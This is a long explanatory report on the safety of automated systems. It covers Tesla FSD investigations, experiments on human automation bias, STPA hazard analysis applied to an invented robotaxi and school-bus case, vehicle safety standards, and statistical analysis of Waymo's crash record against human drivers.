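Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras, so Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated version of the software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

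NHTSA upgraded this inquiry in March 2026 and asked Tesla for more evidence in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggests that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. Fog and glare also make it harder for the driver to see, so the driver and the cameras are likely to miss some of the same hazards.

The other inquiry, which began in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. At the start, NHTSA counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. By December 2025 it was looking at 62 complaints. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that many of the drivers said the car had given no warning. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

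On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this. Tesla now monitors drivers mainly with a camera inside the car, but its manual says this does not work if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, or if the light is poor. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes, based on partly redacted federal filings. A system that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it.

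Tesla's messages to drivers have not always matched its manual. Asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using Full Self-Driving, chief executive Elon Musk replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic. A Florida jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot.

### Approving a recommendation within seconds

Automation bias is the main worry when people approve a machine's recommendations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on it. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

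People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for those with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a tested system, but cannot reliably tell when it is wrong.

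*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture held enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to the AI's answer 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public group, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public group.

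Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, though their design cannot prove it. The public survey took place three years earlier. No lives depended on the cadets' answers, and the experiment did not test whether people notice a danger when the machine raises no alert, which is closer to what drivers and the staff preparing targets for Iran had to do.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the total in which the AI gave any advice, so the 45% seems to include many trials in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to change. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian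 airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

Wrong advice can mislead doctors even in their own specialty. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion after giving them suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

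### Why adding a person can make things worse

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own.

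Two of the experiments show the difference, because the AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

A simple calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases. The person corrects a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. The final error rate is

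e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The person improves the result only if ec is larger than (1 − e)f. This is harder when the machine is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. The table shows how often a person who catches half of the errors can wrongly override the machine before doing more harm than good.

| Machine's error rate | Highest tolerable share of correct answers overridden |
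|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but they often aren't. Stopping a robotaxi unnecessarily usually does much less harm than letting it hit someone. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the limit in the last row rises from 0.05% to about 5%, and a fairly cautious supervisor becomes worth having.

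Combining AI with human judgment has worked in practice in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Digital Health*), AI sorted X-rays by risk and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists made the decisions. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results.

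### Conditions for effective supervision

The radiologists in Sweden had time to study each X-ray for themselves, and nothing irreversible happened while they did. Drivers and air defence crews rarely have that much time. Bainbridge argued that an industrial plant needs an automatic response to any failure that develops within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By that standard, designers can't count on a driver to prevent a crash if the car gives a warning only immediately beforehand.

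Time helps a supervisor only if they have something to check the machine against. People who could recognise birds improved on the AI, while Patriot crews had little information besides the software's label. Independent information can come from a second sensor, a recent satellite image or the supervisor's own expertise. Seeing the machine's answer first can make a person's judgement less independent, so it may help to have people record their judgement beforehand, as the aircraft experiments did.

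Supervisors also need to learn when the machine tends to be wrong, but if it is very reliable, they mostly see it being right in daily use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Supervisors can get the missing feedback by practicing on simulated failures. Bainbridge warned against making the real machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

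Supervisors have to fit checking the machine around their other work. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) consider a hypothetical AI that advises air traffic controllers. If its suggestions take too long to understand, a busy controller may start ignoring them all, or accept them without understanding them.

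Finally, a supervisor needs the authority to stop the machine, and stopping must be safe. A person who can only stop a car at the roadside can cause delays but is unlikely to send it into danger, whereas the remote agent in Austin could make a car move after it had correctly stopped. Authority also doesn't help if the supervisor isn't paying attention. The Uber operator could brake but was not watching the road.

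A human supervisor counts as a safeguard only to the extent that someone has measured how many errors people catch in that job, with realistic time pressure, information and workload. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 cases. If supervisors catch 99% of these errors, as its developer assumes, one in a million cases will end badly. If they catch only 60%, one in 25,000 will, which is 40 times as many.

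## How can a whole system be analysed before it is used?

Engineers can begin System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004, before they have built anything. They start with the commands that people and machines give one another, and ask when each command would be dangerous. With older methods, they start with the parts of a design and ask how each could fail. Analysts using STPA often find hazards that the older methods miss, but they also miss some, and the same analyst may not produce the same list of hazards twice.

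### What part-by-part methods do

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a design, the ways each part can fail, and how each failure would affect the whole system. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. If a blocked camera on a robotaxi scores 5, 2 and 3 on five-point scales, its combined score is 30 out of a possible 125.

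A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an accident down to the combinations of events that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Suppose a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus only if its software misses the bus's lights and a remote agent also gives a wrong answer. If each error occurs independently in 1 of 100 cases, the probability that the robotaxi passes the bus is 1 in 10,000.

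Both methods suit parts that wear out or break, such as the battery cells in the Boeing 787. Leveson and Thomas argue that the methods suit software less well, because they assume that parts behave the same way together as they do alone, and that failures are random enough to have a probability. Their handbook describes a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front during a planned test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Its designers had intended it to make such substitutions, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew. No part had failed, so an engineer would have had no failure to enter in an FMEA table.

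### The four steps of STPA

Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. A hazard should describe the whole system. For example, "the car does not keep a safe distance from obstacles" is a hazard, and brake failure is only one possible cause, so the hazard also covers accidents in which the brakes work perfectly. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the car must keep a safe distance.

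The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people, organisations and machines give commands to which others, and what feedback they get back. Every controller acts on a model of the thing it controls, and that model may be wrong.

In the third step, analysts take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action:

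- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires.
- It gives a command that is dangerous in that situation.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it going too long.

The situation is essential. Applying an aircraft's brakes is safe after landing and dangerous during take-off.

Finally, analysts build causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a correct command might not have its intended effect. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an aircraft lands but its automatic brakes do not engage. The sensors and the brake computer may both be working as designed, but the anti-skid system has briefly brought the measured wheel speed to zero, so the computer treats the aircraft as already stopped.

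STPA's steps don't depend on how the software works inside, so analysts can apply them to machine learning. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tries STPA on three machine-learning systems, including one that warns of sepsis in premature babies, and finds that the method needs only a few adaptations.

### A robotaxi, its remote staff and a stopped school bus

The following example applies STPA to a simplified, invented robotaxi service. The losses are that someone dies or is hurt, and that an ambulance or other traffic cannot get through. Two hazards could lead to them:

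- H1: The car drives past a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
- H2: The car stands still where it blocks the road.

Avoiding one hazard can cause the other. For example, a car that never moves near a bus avoids H1 but causes H2. The control structure has three levels.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Company managers | Staffing, training, software releases, areas and hours of service | Incident logs, police citations, complaints |
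| Remote agent | "Signals on" or "signals off", in answer to the car's question | Images from the car |
| Driving software | Hold the car still, or drive on | Cameras, lidar, wheel speed |

Even this small table shows two gaps. Nobody tells the agent afterwards whether an answer was right, and managers hear about many violations only if somebody outside the company records them.

The next table goes through the four types of unsafe control action for two of the commands.

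| Type | Software's command to hold the car still | Agent's answer, "signals off" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car does not stop for a bus with its signals on (H1) | The signals are off, but the car waits for an answer and blocks the road (H2) |
| Given wrongly | The car stops for a parked bus with its signals off, with an ambulance behind (H2) | The signals are on (H1) |
| Badly timed | The car stops only when it is already beside the bus (H1) | The signals come on after the agent looks but before the answer arrives (H1) |
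| Stopped too soon or kept too long | The car drives on while the stop arm is still out (H1), or stays after the bus has gone (H2) | Does not apply, because the answer is a single message |

The most serious entry is probably that the car stops correctly and then drives on while the bus's stop arm is still out. In one scenario, the agent gives the wrong answer because glare hides the lights in the image, or because other vehicles are passing the bus and the agent concludes that it is not loading. The software then accepts that answer, as happened in Austin. In another scenario, the answer was right when given but is out of date by the time the car drives on.

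In a third scenario, no answer is wrong, but another rule in the software, such as one for getting out of a bus's way, overrides the command to hold. Waymo's August 2025 release had a fault of this kind. The command can also fail on its way to the wheels, for instance if the computer restarts and releases the brakes.

Each scenario leads to a testable requirement. The numbers here are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

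| Scenario | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers wrongly | The car drives on only if the agent and its own software both find the signals off | On a closed course, agents deliberately answer "signals off" at a bus with its signals on. The car must stay still in all 300 trials |
| The answer is out of date | The car discards answers based on images more than 2 seconds old | Engineers delay answers by 5 seconds and switch the signals on in between |
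| Another rule overrides the hold | No rule for clearing the road may end a hold for a school bus | In simulation, every new release meets a stopped bus while the car is in its way |
| The computer restarts | The brakes stay on during a restart | Engineers cut the computer's power during a hold |
| No agent is free | After 30 seconds the question goes to a reserve team, and the car keeps holding | Staff handle three times the usual number of questions in a drill |
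| Managers learn of violations too late | The company logs every stopped school bus its cars meet and reviews every pass within a day | Auditors compare the log with a sample of raw video |

The first requirement makes H2 more likely. The reserve team does not solve that problem if the software keeps misreading the bus, so the company would also need a safe way to move the car, perhaps by sending someone to it.

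This analysis was much easier to write after the real incidents than it would have been before them. The example shows that each known cause fits naturally into STPA, but not that a team working in 2024 would have identified every one.

### A surgical robot and a missile defence system

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, used STPA on RAVEN II, a surgical robot used for research. They identified three hazards: the arms could move unintentionally, the arms or instruments could collide or come under unintended stress, and the robot could stop responding during an operation. They then turned the possible causes into 45 scenarios and tested them by corrupting data in the robot's software while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement.

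In nine of the 23 scenarios that involved the surgeon's console or the control calculations, the software detected a dangerous command and stopped the robot. In others the arms jumped, sometimes hard enough to break their own cables, and each broken cable took almost an hour to repair. The researchers also found that nothing monitored the robot while it moved its arms into their starting position, and that the safety controller received no feedback from the motors or brakes, although the robot's original specification had required such feedback.

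That last discovery is a good reason to analyse control and feedback, because a search for broken parts would not find a missing connection. But most of the 2,146 test runs had no visible effect or crashed the system before it could record one. The tests also inserted faults, so they are weaker evidence about accidents in which every part works as designed.

The best-known military use of the method was on the American Ballistic Missile Defense System. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006) explain in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* that the system combined several elements that different programmes had developed independently. Part-by-part methods are weakest on systems like this. According to Leveson's lecture slides, the analysts found so many ways an interceptor could be launched by accident that the military delayed deployment and testing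 for six months. In many of these, every component was working as intended. The result is impressive, although the account comes from the method's inventor.

McCarthy (2013) applied the same approach to friendly fire in *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention*, a thesis on ground-based missile systems. If an analyst had asked when the order "Bring your launchers to ready" would be dangerous, they would have had a good chance of spotting the problem with automatic mode that led to the second Patriot shootdown.

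### Do analysts find more with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas write that, across many comparisons, STPA always found everything the traditional methods did and much more, at far lower cost. Other researchers have found a smaller advantage.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. Each group of seven then analysed the software for a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system, using a different method for each. STPA produced the most safety requirements, on average 44% of the total, compared with 33% for FMEA and 23% for fault trees. It also took the longest, at 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

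These percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of everything the students wrote down. They don't measure what proportion of the real dangers each method identified. Each average is also based on only three group reports.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) had one experienced analyst apply FMEA and another apply STPA to a system that automatically brakes a car before a collision. The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst listed 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards were missing from the FMEA list, and eight of the FMEA hazards were missing from the STPA list. (A diagram in the paper gives nine instead of 11, but the detailed list supports 11.) The STPA analysis described causes in more detail. Because only one person used each method, the differences may have come from the analysts rather than the methods.

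The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Some FMEA hazards were variants of a single STPA hazard. Counting those variants as one leaves 19 FMEA hazards, and the STPA analyst found 11 of these, or 58%. If that analyst found 58% of all the hazards, the total is about 38, since the STPA list has 22. The two lists together contain 30, so both analysts would have missed about eight. The true number could easily be higher, because this calculation assumes that the two analysts' misses were independent. Neither analyst found any hazard involving human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

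The comparison most favourable to STPA comes from a fertiliser plant, which Leveson describes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Before the plant opened, an expert team used HAZOP, a method in which analysts ask how each condition, such as flow or pressure, could deviate from the design. The team recommended 436 actions but did not identify a missing valve function that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that knew nothing about the fire then applied STPA and anticipated its cause, with less than half the people and time.

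That is strong evidence that STPA can find a real flaw that experts missed, but weaker evidence that it is better in general, because the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something. A fair test would also include plants where the STPA team went first. Leveson herself says most published comparisons are weak, partly because STPA teams often have little experience with the method.

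### How much depends on the analysts' imagination

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but analysts still have to think of the situations in which each type could occur. An analyst who didn't know that a robotaxi had a rule for clearing a bus's path could fill in every cell of the school-bus table and still miss the scenario in which that rule overrides the hold.

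Tests of STPA's consistency support this criticism. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other whole-system methods. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability when the same analyst repeated the work, and only weak to moderate accuracy against a reference analysis. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme), a smaller comparison of four methods, found that STPA had the highest hit rate, but again one analyst applied each method.

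Older methods have the same weakness. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* criticises a software version of HAZOP for relying heavily on expert judgement and on complete models of the system. The practical remedy is to have several analysts work separately and then compare their results. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, a study of a related method, Dallat and Salmon found that individual analysts did poorly but that their pooled results were much better. When experts reviewed the "false alarms", they judged some of them to be credible risks.

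Adding people helps most if they know different things. A remote agent, a bus driver and an engineer who maintains the prediction software would probably contribute more to the school bus analysis than three safety analysts from the same department.

STPA also gives no probabilities, so a company with 200 scenarios needs another way to decide which to deal with first. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis on American defence projects, suggests ranking them by how effective the available safeguards are. This avoids inventing failure rates for software, but analysts must still judge that effectiveness.

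### Three standards for road vehicles

According to *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it, though a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to do so. Higher ratings require a stricter development process.

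ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. The cause may be a sensor or algorithm that is inadequate for the situation, or foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such problems, like low sun or an unusual vehicle, and run tests to find conditions nobody has listed. The standard would cover Uber's software in Tempe, which discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed her label.

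UL 4600 (2020), a standard written mainly by Philip Koopman, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument must cover the vehicle, its maintenance and software updates, and the people who support it. UL 4600 lists many things to consider but sets no pass mark, such as a number of test miles, so its value depends on how critically an independent reviewer examines the argument.

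The three standards overlap, but the school bus example shows their main differences. ISO 26262 covers a camera that stops sending images, while ISO 21448 covers low sun that hides the bus's lights from a working camera. A UL 4600 safety case should cover whether the remote staff have enough time to look at each image.

### A fragment of a safety case

A full safety case can be hundreds of pages long, and some regulators now require one. This invented fragment covers only the moment when the car decides whether to drive on.

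| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On school days in Austin, the car wrongly drives on past a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters |
| Argument | The car drives on only if its software and a remote agent both find the signals off. Each is wrong at most once in 100 cases, and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| Evidence | In 1,000 staged encounters, the software missed active signals 3 times. In a separate set of 1,000, agents missed them 4 times |
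| Doubt | The software and the agent see the same camera images, so glare could mislead both |

The evidence supports an error rate below 1% for each check, but multiplying the rates is valid only if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.1, the probability that both checks are wrong is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099, or about 0.0011. The car would then wrongly drive on about once in 900 encounters, 11 times as often as the company claims.

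Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater because, if it is correct, the claim fails however good the other evidence is. More tests of the agents or the software separately would not remove the doubt. The company could show both the same difficult images and count how often they err together. It could also give one of them independent information, such as a radio signal from the bus.

If a company writes the doubt down, a reviewer can ask what the company did about it. But companies write their own safety cases and want them to succeed. Leveson points to the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for what could make it unsafe.

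### Checking the analysis against the world

Simulation lets engineers run dangerous scenarios thousands of times without endangering anyone. It has to be closed-loop, meaning that the simulated surroundings respond to the system's actions, and in the school bus case it should include delayed and mistaken answers from remote staff. Its main weakness is that somebody has to program the situations, so if the analysts did not think of a bus that stops on the far side of a junction, their simulator probably doesn't contain one.

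Staged deployment exposes the system to situations nobody programmed, while limiting harm. A company might begin with a person in the driver's seat, then run a few driverless cars, and add more only if certain assumptions hold. The stages have to include the hazard in question, because a fleet that expands during the summer holidays, for example, may complete every stage without encountering a school bus.

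The early stages also need to last long enough for rare failures to appear. Suppose 50 cars each meet two stopped school buses a day, and one encounter in 1,000 results in a violation. The company should expect an average of one violation every ten school days, but there is a 37% chance that the first ten days will pass without any. The company would need about 30 school days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

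Monitoring should continue after full deployment, because the assumptions behind an analysis can stop being true. Leveson gives the example of Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, which exploded in 2014. Tests had shown that a catalyst did not react with the liquid used to warm up the reactors. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, and similar incidents at other Shell plants did not lead staff at Moerdijk to question the assumption.

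She recommends turning such assumptions into early warning signs. For the school bus, the company could track how often the software and the agents disagree, how old the images are when answers arrive, and how often another rule tries to end a hold. Any of these could reveal a problem before a car passes a bus. Engineers should also repeat the relevant tests when they update the software. If Waymo's engineers had tested the August 2025 release in a simulation where a car waits in the way of a stopped school bus, they might have found the fault before any car encountered a real bus.

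## Can a safety record show that a system is safe?

A safety record can show that a particular harm is rarer than some benchmark in the places and conditions the record covers. The rarer the harm, the longer the record has to be. Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough to show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but not far enough to show the same for deaths. The public records of surgical AI and automated weapons are much weaker.

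### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than r, a company needs a failure-free run so long that a car with rate r would have had only a 1 − C chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives

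n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the distance a car must drive without a death is −ln(0.05), or about 3.00, divided by 0.0000000109, which is about 275 million miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries requires 3.9 million miles.

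A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Even a fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of failing the test at 275 million miles because of at least one death.

Small improvements take far longer to prove. A fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take 518 years to cover that distance.

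Waymo's fleet is much larger than that. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 220 million at the end of March. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July but would still need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion.

Those miles included fatal crashes. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three fatal crashes involving Waymos by late August 2026, none of them considered the Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers hit an empty Waymo from behind. The third happened after June in Dallas, where an SUV hit a pedestrian who then collided with a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car*.

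Waymo's record of two deaths in 271 million miles rules out only death rates above about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate. This calculation is harsh on Waymo because it attributes the whole of a crash to Waymo even though other vehicles were involved. But excluding the deaths because someone else was to blame would be too generous, unless the human benchmark also excluded blameless drivers. Waymo itself says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

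### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's newest comparison covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes that involve | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
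| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only on graphs, so the intervals here are calculated from the crash counts, with the human benchmark taken as exact. The count of three serious crashes could rise, because Waymo leaves a case out of that category until it has the police report.

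The human benchmark is the main source of doubt. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most and, for injuries, correct for the estimated 32% of crashes not reported to police. Waymo employees wrote the underlying study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), but it passed peer review and outsiders can download the data.

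For years almost nobody outside Waymo had done a comparable analysis. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answered that we don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagreed, but quoted an expert who said the evidence would be more credible if it didn't come from Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, has since done its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the official description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. That rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgements are subjective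 and the mileage still comes from Waymo, but the comparison does not rely on a correction for unreported human crashes.

The two studies disagree most about San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human benchmark at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to dense parts of the city. As a rough check, Waymo's overall injury rate of 0.67 is 55% below the uncorrected human average of 1.49 in the IIHS study. The benefit therefore seems real, but its size depends a lot on the benchmark.

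An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than cars in general and 90% fewer than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. This weakens an objection from critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), who argue that comparing new robotaxis with old cars and distracted drivers may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

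Empty cars also complicate the safety record, since nobody inside them can get hurt. Hubbard reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

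Comparisons with professional drivers remain unsettled. Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo has more serious crashes per mile than New York's for-hire drivers, but Miller (2026) says the claim is wrong. Waymo says no public data allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

Other robotaxi companies have published much less. Zoox, which Amazon owns, reported 53 crashes up to the end of 2024, and Teoh and colleagues judged that 10 of them were or might have been serious enough to report to the police. They could not calculate a crash rate without Zoox's mileage. They had the same problem with Cruise, which had 38 such crashes in driverless operation in 2023, compared with Waymo's 16.

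### What a good average can hide

A system can have a good average safety record and still be dangerous in some places. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere. A robotaxi has 0.6 on most streets but 12 beside schools, where it drives 1% of its miles. Its average is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 12, or about 0.71. That is 82% lower than the human rate, even though the robotaxi's rate beside schools is three times the human rate.

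Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls such patterns risk hot spots. He imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He argues that few people would accept this, even with 30,000 fewer deaths.

Waymo's figures are reassuring about pedestrians as a group, but they don't separate children from adults. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as the school bus violations in Austin. Waymo's cars had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than the benchmark, a smaller reduction than the 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

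Software updates also weaken old evidence, because Waymo combines miles from every version it has used. Suppose a new version drives about 4 million miles a week for six weeks. If nobody dies in those 24 million miles, the company can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. Injuries are more informative. At Waymo's usual rate, the fleet would have about 16 injury crashes in that time, so an update that doubled the rate would probably be noticeable.

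A safety record also may not apply to new places. Waymo operates in more than ten cities, but its comparison covers five, none with much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. Both studies exclude freeways, so neither shows how Waymo's cars handle freeway construction zones.

The exposure formula also treats each mile as independent, although robotaxis with the same software can fail together. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports Koopman's example of a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in which 2% fail when the traffic lights go out, leaving 20 cars in trouble at once. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles without going through an earthquake.

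### The long tail of rare events

In his best-known argument, which concerns what happens after testing, Koopman (2018) imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all.

The second car can meet 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The same billion-mile test reveals only about 1% of them. After engineers fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, so the testing and repair have reduced the rate of surprises by only about 1%.

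The two cars start with identical safety records, but the first car's incident log would consist almost entirely of repeats, while nearly every incident in the second car's log would be of a new kind. A company could therefore learn a lot by tracking what share of its incidents are of a new kind, and regulators could ask for that figure.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that real roads resemble the second case, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign may be about to cross, while a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole may be stopping traffic. He doubts that companies can collect enough training data to cover everything, and considers remote staff essential for the foreseeable future.

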